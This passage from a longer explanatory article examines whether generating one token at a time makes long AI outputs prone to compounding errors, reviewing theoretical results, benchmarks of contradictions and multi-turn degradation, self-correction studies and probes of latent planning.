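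The size of the model class is a bigger problem. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, a number whose natural logarithm is about 11 billion. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 points, the formula would require about 2.2 trillion complete texts. The true requirement is surely lower, since most of those settings behave almost identically or are useless, but Foster and colleagues list the right measure of complexity as an open problem. Their result removes length as an obstacle in principle, but it doesn't guarantee how any particular chat model will perform. It is also compatible with Bachmann and Nagarajan's graph task, in which models fitted the training graphs almost perfectly but guessed on new ones, because a large enough class can contain many models that fit the training data and fail elsewhere.

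### A test with brackets

Foster and colleagues tested their theory on an artificial language with three kinds of brackets, in which a text is valid if all brackets close in the right order. For example, "([()]){}" is valid and "([)]" is not. They first trained a small GPT-2-style network, the expert, to complete strings that needed exactly H more symbols. They then trained a second network of the same design, from random parameters, on the expert's outputs and measured how often it produced a valid string. Because the two networks had the same design, the second was able to represent the first.

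With the number of training texts held fixed, the second network did worse as H increased. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, because closing more brackets correctly takes a more complex expert, and they report that a measure based on the size of the expert's weights also grew with H. The explanation is plausible, but the measure is indirect, and a defender of LeCun could answer that long essays are harder than short ones for the same reason. Foster and colleagues are generous when they describe the language results in their introduction as largely independent of H, even though they call them "more nuanced" than the others.

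The theory's predictions held better when a longer horizon didn't change the task. In two tasks that don't involve text, a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert hardly depended on length across horizons of 50 to 500 steps, and in the game it shrank slightly.

### When no available model is right

A network of fixed size is unlikely to contain the exact distribution of human writing, so misspecification is the normal case. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that the guarantee can then fail. If the best model in the class has a squared distance of ε² from the truth, training on the log loss can select a model whose squared distance is of order ε²H, where H is the text length in tokens. If ε² is 0.0001, the best model loses at most 1 point out of 100. Ignoring constants, the model selected by training could have a squared distance of 0.1 for 1,000-token texts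 and lose up to 32 points. At 10,000 tokens, the bound no longer guarantees anything.

One of their constructions shows how this happens. In everyday terms, suppose that every request has exactly one right reply, that one request in 1,000 is in Welsh, and that training has to choose between two models:

- Model A answers every English request correctly but gives each correct Welsh token a probability of only 10%.
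- Model B writes perfect Welsh, but for a certain share s of all requests, all of them in English, it gets the first token wrong 20% of the time.

Model A fails on 0.1% of requests, so it is better than model B unless s is below 0.5%. The ranking by log loss is different because it depends on the length of the replies. Each Welsh token adds 2.3 to model A's log loss, so its average loss for replies of H tokens is 0.001 × 2.3 × H. Model B's average loss is 0.22 × s at any length. Training therefore selects model B whenever s is below about 0.01 × H.

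| Reply length (tokens) | Average loss of model A | Largest s at which training selects B | Requests on which B then fails | Requests on which A fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 0.07 | 31% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 90 | 0.21 | 93% | 19% | 0.1% |

A bad reply can lower quality by at most one point, but its log loss has no upper limit and grows with every token. When replies are long, training will make the replies to many common requests worse if that avoids giving a tiny probability to the replies to a few rare ones. Foster and colleagues also found that the factor of H disappears under a stricter definition of misspecification, which heavily penalises a model for giving real texts far too low a probability. Model A would count as a very poor model by that definition.

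The model's own prefixes play no part in this example, because model A's Welsh is just as bad after a correct prefix. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a case in which no token depends on the ones before it, so there is no feedback loop. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the log loss still increases the best achievable error by a factor of order H, and removing exposure bias would not prevent this.

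Rohatgi and colleagues found that an alternative to next-token prediction, the ρ-estimator from statistics, can in principle keep error within a constant factor of the best possible at any length. It compares candidate models in pairs on complete texts, using a score between −1 and 1 so that no single text can dominate. However, it has to find the model that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for a large network.

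They also proved that no objective built from separate losses for each token can avoid a factor of order H in general, even if the method has access to the true probabilities up to each position. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the proof uses models that share no parameters between positions, and the best achievable error in it is 2⁻ᴴ. At 100 tokens that is below 10⁻³⁰, and an error a hundred times larger would still be harmless. The Welsh example is more worrying because the damage there is large enough to notice.

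Their remaining result concerns how far efficient algorithms can reduce the factor in autoregressive linear models, a simplified kind of language model in which the features of the text are fixed and training adjusts only their weights. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can make the factor grow more slowly than every power of H, as the logarithm of H does. With a vocabulary of two tokens, they could efficiently reduce the factor only by a constant multiple, though that constant could be as large as they chose.

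Jiang and colleagues have since improved on this for the two-token case, with an efficient algorithm that has a factor of order √H. At a length of 10,000 tokens, their algorithm reduces the factor from about 10,000 to about 100, ignoring constants. They also proved, under another standard assumption, that no efficient algorithm that must return a model from the same class can do better in general. No one has shown a similar gain for transformers.

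These theorems partly support both sides. LeCun's supporters can say that the objective itself may make long outputs worse than they need to be, and that more data would not help. Defenders of next-token prediction can say that the damage scales with the error of the best available model, which a larger network can reduce, and that the proofs describe worst cases. A factor of H is not in itself milder than LeCun's formula, because his failure rate, 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ, is also never more than eH. In LeCun's argument, H multiplies an error per token that never reaches zero, whereas in the result of Rohatgi and colleagues it multiplies the best model's error on whole texts. They leave open whether their framework is still meaningful for pretraining when that error is large. If even the best available model has a small flaw at every token, its error on whole texts grows with length before training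 adds any error of its own.

### Errors in a few key tokens

Another reply leaves the objective alone and changes the model of error. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide the n tokens of an output into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, and the rest, which grammar and nearby words largely determine. Each kind has its own error rate:

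$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

One argument is that the error rate of ordinary tokens approaches zero as context builds up, so the key tokens decide the outcome. Its proponents cite Fang and colleagues, who found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. A model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on those tokens had a correlation of −0.96 with its performance on long-context tasks, while its perplexity on the other 91% was almost uninformative.

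If key tokens remain 9% of the text as it gets longer, the probability of success still falls exponentially with length, but more slowly. The argument therefore depends on the number of key tokens, k, growing more slowly than the text. The table assumes 90 key tokens in a text of 1,000, a 1% error rate on each, and no errors anywhere else.

| Growth in the number of key tokens | Success at 1,000 tokens | Success at 10,000 tokens | Success at 100,000 tokens |
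|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 40% | 0.01% | almost 0 |
| With the square root of length | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| With the logarithm of length | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| None | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Arbuzov and colleagues think that k grows more slowly than length and may stop growing, since even a book rests on a limited number of critical decisions. As evidence for a ceiling, they cite a system that compresses its context by 99% and loses less than 1.5% in accuracy. But that system shows how little of a text a model has to keep to use it, and writing a text may involve many more decisions. A single wrong token, such as a digit in a dose, can also ruin an answer without depending on distant context. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that they combined findings from separate studies and that no one has measured k and both error rates on the same benchmark.

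### Errors that a model can undo

In Miranda's two-state alternative to LeCun's formula, a model goes off track with probability e at each step and returns with probability r. The chance a_t of being on track after t steps follows from the chance one step earlier:

$$a_t=(1-e)\,a_{t-1}+r\,(1-a_{t-1})$$

For a model that starts on track, the solution is

$$a_t=\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^t$$

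The second term shrinks with every step, so the chance settles at r/(e + r). An average spell off track lasts 1/r tokens. With e at 1%, the results are:

| Chance of returning (r) | Average spell off track | On track at token 100 | On track at token 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never ends | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 tokens | 39% | 9% |
| 1% | 100 tokens | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 10 tokens | 91% | 91% |
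| 50% | 2 tokens | 98% | 98% |

The first row is LeCun's case. Any fixed r above zero changes the long-run result, although a very small one helps little. With r at 10%, a text of 1,000 tokens contains about 90 off-track tokens and one of 2,000 contains about 181, so the number grows in proportion to length instead of with its square.

This model also makes a doubtful assumption, that r stays constant. A wrong name is easy to correct in the next sentence, but it may be much harder once three pages of argument depend on it. If r falls the longer a mistake goes uncorrected, some mistakes could last until the end of the response. Chat models do sometimes correct themselves, but we can't infer from an example of self-correction how r changes with length.

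A separate program that checks the output can correct a model's mistakes, so Miranda thinks the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with and without such a verifier. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes this idea. In its analysis, a checker inspects the text so far and replaces a faulty prefix with a sound one, so an early mistake makes later ones more likely only until the next inspection. The paper also finds that such checks are ineffective when quality depends on the whole text and can't be judged from a prefix. This may well be true of an essay's balance, or of whether its ending justifies its opening.

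### Practice on the model's own outputs

Training affects both e and r. Teacher forcing gives a model practice at continuing human text, which mainly lowers e. It teaches recovery only where the text contains a mistake followed by a correction. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it wrote itself, including their mistakes. If an answer first names Sydney as Australia's capital, then corrects this and earns a high score, training makes the correction more likely after that mistake, which raises r. But the answer usually gets a single score, so the same update also makes "Sydney" more likely. Training discourages the mistake only if answers without it score better.

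In 2011, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, in which the learner acts and an expert labels the right action in each situation the learner reaches. Scheduled sampling, from 2015, exposes a language model to some of its own tokens during training. *On-policy distillation* applies the same idea of training on what the learner produces to a small "student" model that learns from a larger "teacher". As *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) explains, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies target probabilities for each token. A 1,000-token answer yields 1,000 targets, whereas reinforcement learning might yield a single score.

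Distillation also makes exposure bias easier to measure, because the teacher's probabilities are known. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measures it in a student model that handles images and text, using 1,000 examples with responses longer than 100 tokens. The researchers added up the student's divergence from its teacher twice, once on reference prefixes and once on prefixes the student wrote. The gap between the two totals widened as the output got longer. This is direct evidence of a mismatch in a model trained the ordinary way, though disagreement with a teacher is not always an error that a reader would notice.

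Foster and colleagues proved that if the model class contains the true distribution and positions share parameters, even a learner that can consult the expert during its own attempts cannot improve the general dependence on length. They also describe cases in which interaction helps for another reason. In one, the expert's first move follows a very complicated pattern, but the right response to any first move is simple. A learner with only recordings has to master the complicated pattern, whereas one that practises can make any first move and learn to continue from it. Similarly, a model that can continue any reasonable opening of an essay does not need to reproduce how often people use each one. For misspecified models, Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether interactive training can improve on the factor of H, though their lower bound already covers some interactive methods.

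Reinforcement learning also depends on the model already producing good answers some of the time. If it writes a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts and training samples 16 answers per problem, about 98% of problems will yield no correct proof to reward. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies how next-token training prepares a model for this stage. It measures coverage by the share of texts from the true distribution to which the model assigns a probability at least N times too low, where N is the number of attempts allowed; a small share means good coverage.

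Chen and colleagues proved that coverage need not get worse with length, even when the KL divergence between whole texts grows in proportion to it. In their experiments on a graph task, the divergence after training rose with length while coverage stayed about the same. This is encouraging for combining pretraining with reinforcement learning, but the proof again assumes that the model class contains the true distribution, and it applies to the model with the highest likelihood. For stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that developers use to train networks, they found a dependence on length that went away only when they rescaled the updates.

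Even with good coverage, reinforcement learning can correct only the errors that the reward detects. A proof checker will reject a false step wherever it occurs, but a reward model that gives a whole report one score may miss a contradiction between pages two and nine, in which case training won't discourage similar contradictions.

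## What happens to accuracy and focus as outputs grow

Researchers have to measure how often a model errs at each point in a text and what it does after an error, because theory can't settle either question. They have done so mostly with stories, mechanical tasks and conversations, and the results depend heavily on the kind of task.

### Contradictions in long stories

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts that mostly ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. One prompt is about a pizza shop manager in rural Alaska who runs into a moose on a late-night delivery. An AI judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, searches each story for contradictions and must quote both conflicting passages. In one story, a grandmother's box of donated books is labeled "Donations - 1983", but a character later says the grandmother gave them away in the late 1970s.

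If contradictions turn up at a constant rate of λ per 10,000 words, the chance that a story of L words contains none is

$$P(\text{none})=e^{-\lambda L/10{,}000}$$

For small error rates, this is the same curve as LeCun's formula, with words in place of tokens. The last two columns of the table apply it to the measured rates.

| Model | Detected contradictions per 10,000 words | 9,000-word stories with none | Length at which half the stories have none |
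|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.113 | 90% | 61,000 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 76% | 23,000 words |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 63% | 13,000 words |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 4% | 2,000 words |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.664 | 4% | 1,900 words |

GPT-5's stories averaged 9,050 words and 0.09 detected contradictions each, which gives a similar figure, 91%. The last two rows are extrapolations, because those models wrote only about 1,500 words on average despite the instructions.

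To test the judge, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate contradictions, and the judge found only 550 of them. If it misses GPT-5's contradictions at the same rate, about 83% of 9,000-word stories have none, and the half-way length falls to about 34,000 words. But the judge also flagged 72 passages in the test stories that were not among the planted errors, or 0.36 per story, four times as many as it found in a typical GPT-5 story. Some of these may have been unplanned errors by the model that wrote the stories. If most were false alarms, GPT-5's true error rate could be lower than measured. Two professional web novelists, paid a dollar a story, did worse than the judge, finding about 14% of the planted errors on average.

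Li and colleagues plotted contradictions against length for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. For both models, the count rose roughly in proportion to length, as it would with a constant error rate. In the worst case from imitation learning, doubling the length would quadruple the count. The result is therefore evidence against accelerating errors, at least for these models and lengths. It is consistent with LeCun's formula, which assumes a constant error rate and predicts that a long enough story will almost certainly contain a contradiction.

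Growth in the number of contradictions in proportion to length is slower than one might expect, because every new sentence has to agree with all the earlier ones. A story twice as long has about four times as many pairs of sentences that could conflict. If each pair were equally likely to conflict, the number of contradictions would also quadruple.

The position of the errors is also evidence against a collapse late in the story. Contradictions clustered around the middle of the stories and usually conflicted with a fact from the first third. For six of the seven kinds of error that Li and colleagues examined in detail, the average position was between 34% and 49% of the way through.

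Errors tended to occur where the model was uncertain. In two Qwen models, the entropy of the next-token probabilities, a standard measure of uncertainty, was 12% and 19% higher in contradictory passages than in the stories as a whole. This fits the idea of Arbuzov and colleagues that most of the risk of error lies in a small share of the tokens, but it does not show that this share shrinks as texts get longer.

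If "correct" means free of contradictions, a story with one contradiction is outside LeCun's tree of correct answers. Most readers would still call the story coherent, and many would never notice the contradiction. For fiction, the number of contradictions per chapter is a better measure than the chance of having none.

### Tasks that one wrong step ruins

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini 2.5 models on tasks that repeat one operation N times. In the simplest task, the model replaces every letter in a string with the next letter of a short alphabet. With the alphabet ABCD, "ADBAA" becomes "BACBB". Other tasks were adding long numbers and multiplying strings of operators from quantum mechanics. The models could not use a calculator or run code.

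If every step had the same independent risk, the share of completely correct answers would fall exponentially with N. It fell faster than that in all 19 combinations of model and task. Hou and colleagues describe the decline with

$$P(\text{correct})=\exp\!\big(-\beta_0 N\alpha^{N-1}\big)$$

where β₀ is a basic error rate and α is the factor by which the error rate grows with each extra step. When α is 1, the formula reduces to ordinary exponential decay. The fitted values of α were between 1.003 and 1.10, which sounds harmless but isn't. With β₀ at 0.1% and α at 1.05, the chance of a correct answer is 95% at 20 steps, 58% at 50 and practically zero at 100. A constant error rate of 0.1% would give 98%, 95% and 90%.

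Several other curves with a sudden drop fit the data about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the shape. The drop came between 7 and 344 steps, depending on the model and task. All of these lengths are tiny compared with the amount of text the models can take in, so the drop did not come from reaching that limit.

LeCun's formula is therefore too optimistic for tasks like these. But the experiment doesn't show that one error caused the next, because a task with more steps also has a longer input, which could make every step harder, including the first. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue for a mechanism of this kind, in which small inaccuracies build up in attention, the part of the network that retrieves information from earlier tokens, until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters, roughly a noise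 level and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of repetitive tasks, with some deviations, and they also used their account to write prompts that reduced the errors. If they are right, failures on long repetitive tasks come from a lack of precision and are weak evidence about whether a model can reason.

### Errors that lead to more errors

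To test whether one mistake makes another more likely, researchers have to vary the mistakes while keeping the length fixed. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task so simple that a model should never fail it. They gave the model a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and reported the running total.

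Sinha and colleagues start by turning LeCun's formula around. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets 99.9% of steps right has an 80% chance of completing 223 steps without an error. At 99.95%, it has the same chance of completing 446. That improvement would be too small to notice on a test of single questions, so developers could conclude that progress has stalled while the length of task their models can handle is growing quickly.

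This calculation assumes that p stays constant, but in the experiment it did not. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy would have to be about 95.5% to produce that result, which is well below the model's accuracy on the first turn.

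Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, some right and some wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the largest models (over 200 billion parameters) were nearly perfect, so length alone did them little harm. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Increasing model size reduced the harm from length but not the harm from earlier errors.

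A text that already contains many wrong sums will probably contain more, so a model that predicts text well should assign a higher probability to further wrong sums. This effect, self-conditioning, is not quite the same as the usual account of exposure bias, in which a model errs because its own mistakes have led to unfamiliar text. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is why increasing model size doesn't help, since larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern is in their context.

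Thinking models, which write out reasoning before each answer, did not show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewarded them for correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that the software removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the context, and the models' new reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but removing older turns from the context also helped a non-thinking model, which supports the second. Telling models to check their earlier work did not reliably help.

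Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. Without it, even very large models failed to add more than about six numbers at once. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and GPT-5 could add 2,176. If the error rate is constant, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found similar effects within single answers. They tested more than 50 models on tasks with exactly one correct long output, such as multiplying matrices, and scored each element separately. Accuracy was lower later in an answer. When 15% of the elements so far were wrong, only about half of the following ones were right. These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem because the scoring compares elements by position, so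 a model that omits one element and then continues perfectly can still get almost every later element marked wrong.

Amit and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from editing the model's output. In one task, the model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G), so every correct letter depends only on the input. The researchers changed some of the letters the model had already written and had it write the next one again. Adding errors lowered the chance that the next letter was right, and correcting errors raised it by a smaller amount. The correctness of the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters.

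Length had an effect of its own, but it levelled off. After adjusting for earlier errors, Amit and colleagues estimate that 95% of the loss due to length had occurred by about the 67th letter. They edited answers only for this task, and estimated the effect of length statistically rather than by varying length directly. Still, both studies suggest that errors already in the text do more harm than its length.

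So a system can do very long tasks if it keeps errors out of the context. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) breaks a task into tiny steps and has a model answer each in a separate response. The error rate per step was usually around one in 1,000, but it rose to about one in ten when a response ran past 700 tokens, so the system discards overlong responses. Length may not be the cause of the errors, since a model may write a long response because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

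### Recovery from planted errors

The two-state model of error described earlier depends on how often a model recovers from a mistake. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by planting mistakes in solutions to mathematics problems. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and another model altered it, for example by moving a decimal point or turning a multiplication into a division. The first model then continued as if it had written the altered text itself.

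In one problem, an employee earns 1.2 times her normal pay for overtime, but the altered solution uses 1.5 times. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated an overtime rate of $15, then cited the 1.2 given in the problem and corrected the rate to $12.

The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column gives the success rate with a planted error divided by the normal success rate.

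| Model | Normal success rate | With a planted error | Share of normal success retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 12% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 11% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 13% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 44% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 93% |

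For the smallest models, a single error was nearly as unrecoverable as LeCun's argument assumes, but it had little effect on R1's accuracy. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, R1 scored 90.0% with planted errors and 91.9% without.

Reasoning models did well at recovering from planted errors, but Llama and Qwen also recovered nearly half the time without special training in long reasoning. QwQ's recovery rate on GSM8K dropped from 70% to 25% when another model had written the beginning of the solution. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's habit of checking itself depends on the text being in its own style. They also warn that planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones. A wrong number that conflicts with the question is easy to check because the question is still in the context, but a bad assumption on page three of an essay may not conflict with anything.

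Models also seem to correct themselves less often than they could. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by Tsui that presents the same error either as the user's or as the model's own. Fourteen open models often corrected the user's error but not their own, with an average failure rate of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced that rate by 89.3%, to about 7%. This suggests that the models could already find the error but tended not to check for it. Further training can probably make them check more often.

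### Facts and instructions that fade

An answer can also lose focus without contradicting itself. In *Know When To Stop* (2024), Ava Spataru and colleagues studied Wikipedia-style biographies written by Llama 2 models. The models tended to state correct facts first and incorrect ones later, so stopping earlier made the text more accurate but less informative. Part of this pattern may come from how biographies are organized. They usually open with a person's profession and nationality and give obscure details later, and a model would probably get more of those details wrong in any order.

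Chat models can also drift from their instructions as a conversation continues. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) by giving two chatbots instructions about how to behave and letting them talk to each other. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 drifted noticeably within eight rounds. The paper attributes this partly to the instructions receiving a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation gets longer.

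Both studies used models that are now several generations old. A more recent test, *FronTalk* (2026), has models build websites over a series of requests, and the accumulated text can exceed 100,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 did well in the early turns and much worse in the later ones, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were steadier. Limiting the amount of text improved Claude's results, but it still did far worse than when it received everything in a single turn, so length was only part of the problem.

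### Tasks revealed over several turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of giving a model the same task. In one, the model receives the whole task in one message: Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60, so how long will it take? In the other, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals one more detail per message.

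Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, mathematics and summaries. The models performed 39% worse on average when the details of a task arrived one at a time. They kept about 95% of their normal performance when they received the same details together as a list, so splitting up the task had lost little information.

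To see what had gone wrong, the researchers repeated each task ten times. They measured a model's aptitude by its score in the best tenth of its runs, and its unreliability by the gap between its best and worst runs. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. The models could usually still do the task, but whether they did on a given run depended largely on chance. In the conversations, the best and worst runs of the same task were about 50 points apart on a 100-point scale.

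In the typical failure, a model guessed at missing details early, wrote a full answer, and kept relying on it after the user supplied different details. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek R1, did no better than the others, and their replies were longer.

The length of the exchange has little to do with this problem, so the result is not strong evidence that small errors grow over a long conversation. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the problem appeared as soon as Laban and colleagues split a task into two messages, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference. The problem seems to arise because the model commits to an answer before it has the information it needs. Human writers face the same difficulty if they have to start before knowing the assignment, but they can usually discard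 the draft and start again.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) found a similar pattern with questions from real patients. GPT-5's average score was 75.2 on the first question and 59.0 on the next, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Both models' scores then levelled off. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, so this comparison is less controlled than Laban's.

Newer models still score lower in conversation than when they receive the whole task at once. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the main comparison with five models in September 2026. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok had the highest score when it received the whole task at once, but Luna's score dropped the least, so doing a task well and staying steady in conversation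 are partly separate skills.

They also tested how much of the drop came from the models' own earlier replies. They replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027, about a seventh of the average drop, but individual results changed a lot in both directions. On tasks with a right-or-wrong result, the replacement fixed 51% of the failed conversations and made 15% of the successful ones fail. It helped most on tasks that call software functions and hurt performance in programming, presumably because the earlier replies contained useful code.

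Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models keep their abilities and that the trouble is a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user wants. Training results support the claim that the abilities remain. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters in two stages. First, ordinary fine-tuning taught each model to wait or ask a question when details were missing. The second stage used the model as its own teacher. After a conversation that included the model's own replies, training moved its next-token probabilities for the final answer towards those it gave when it received the whole task at once.

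On mathematics problems, the trained models reached between 92% and 100% of their single-turn performance while using up to a third fewer tokens. Both training stages used losses that add up token by token, as pretraining does. They differed from pretraining in the examples and, in the second stage, in the source of the text before the answer and the target probabilities. So developers did not have to give up token-level training, at least for this problem. The result covers only small models and simulated users, and it is not yet known whether the same training would keep a large model on track through a long, untidy project.

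### Mathematics papers by an unreleased model

The most demanding long outputs of 2026 are mathematical. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, most from a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*. About 45% of the papers included proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (November 2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*.

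These papers are a hard test for the claim that long outputs must fail, because one wrong sign can ruin a proof. A proof that passes a check in Lean has no false steps, so about 325 papers are unusually well protected against errors that a human reader would miss. If the unreleased model writes one token at a time, as OpenAI's earlier chat models do, then writing this way does not prevent long, exact and original arguments.

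The papers give much less information about how often the model goes wrong. It produced solutions or progress on roughly 9% of the problems, and the public sees mainly the successes. Most of the failures probably occurred because open problems are hard, not because the model slipped in a long text, but the totals don't separate the two causes. They also don't show how much checking helped the model. A model that can run Lean as it works and repair whatever Lean rejects has the kind of step-by-step verification that LeCun counts as search.

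The papers also can't show that predicting the next token is sufficient training, because OpenAI probably trained this model further after pretraining, as it did GPT-6 Astra. Even if the pretrained model could solve the same problems, that wouldn't show whether it could stay focused in a report or an essay, which often lacks the stated goal and definite end of a proof.

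## Whether models plan an answer before writing it

A model that picks one token at a time could still plan its answer. At each step, the network could work out where the answer is going and favour a token that leads there. An odd word would then do less damage, because the model would still choose later tokens that lead to the same end. A model that only reacts to the last few words should wander, as the Llama base model did when it went from George W. Bush to plant varieties. Evidence that next-token training produces planning, even though planning isn't an explicit goal, would therefore strengthen the case for that training and weaken the case against long outputs.

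The network computes activations for every token, one long list of numbers per layer. Attention lets the network use these activations when it processes later tokens. A plan formed at the end of the prompt could therefore guide the whole answer without appearing in the text.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning narrowly. A model plans only if its internal representation of a later word both causes it to write that word (forward planning) and shapes the words in between so that the planned word fits (backward planning). After reading "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" either way, so this is only forward planning. Long texts need backward planning too. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's story about a double agent, the writer has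 to make the betrayal fit an explanation that comes later.

### What a probe can show

Most of the evidence comes from linear probes. If h is the list of activations at one token, a linear probe predicts a quantity such as the number of tokens left, r, with a weighted sum:

$$\hat r=w\cdot h+b$$

Researchers run the model on many prompts, record h and the true r, and choose the weights w and constant b that make the squared errors small, leaving the model itself unchanged. They then test the probe on new answers. A weighted sum can't do much calculation, so if the probe succeeds, the activations already contain the information in a simple form.

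A probe's success in predicting later text from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses this information. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, yet writing the sequence takes no planning. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the text changes. They can add a vector to the activations (steering) or copy in activations from a different prompt (patching).

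### Estimating how much is left

The experiments in *How Much is Left?* used three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Mistral. One probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt and predicted the length of the answer. The researchers compared it with the best constant guess, which is the median length for the dataset. For Llama, the average errors were:

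| Dataset | Constant guess (tokens) | Probe (tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up to a given number | 150 | 30 | 0.20 |
| Counting down from a given number | 150 | 5 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 59 | 42 | 0.72 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 166 | 115 | 0.69 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice with reasoning) | 204 | 117 | 0.57 |
| OpenThoughts-1k (long reasoning) | 212 | 142 | 0.67 |
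| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 58 | 44 | 0.76 |

The ratio on the natural-language datasets ranged from 0.57 to 0.88 across the three models. If lengths followed a bell curve, these ratios would mean correlations of about 0.82 and 0.47 between predicted and actual length. The activations therefore contain a rough estimate of length before the model has written anything.

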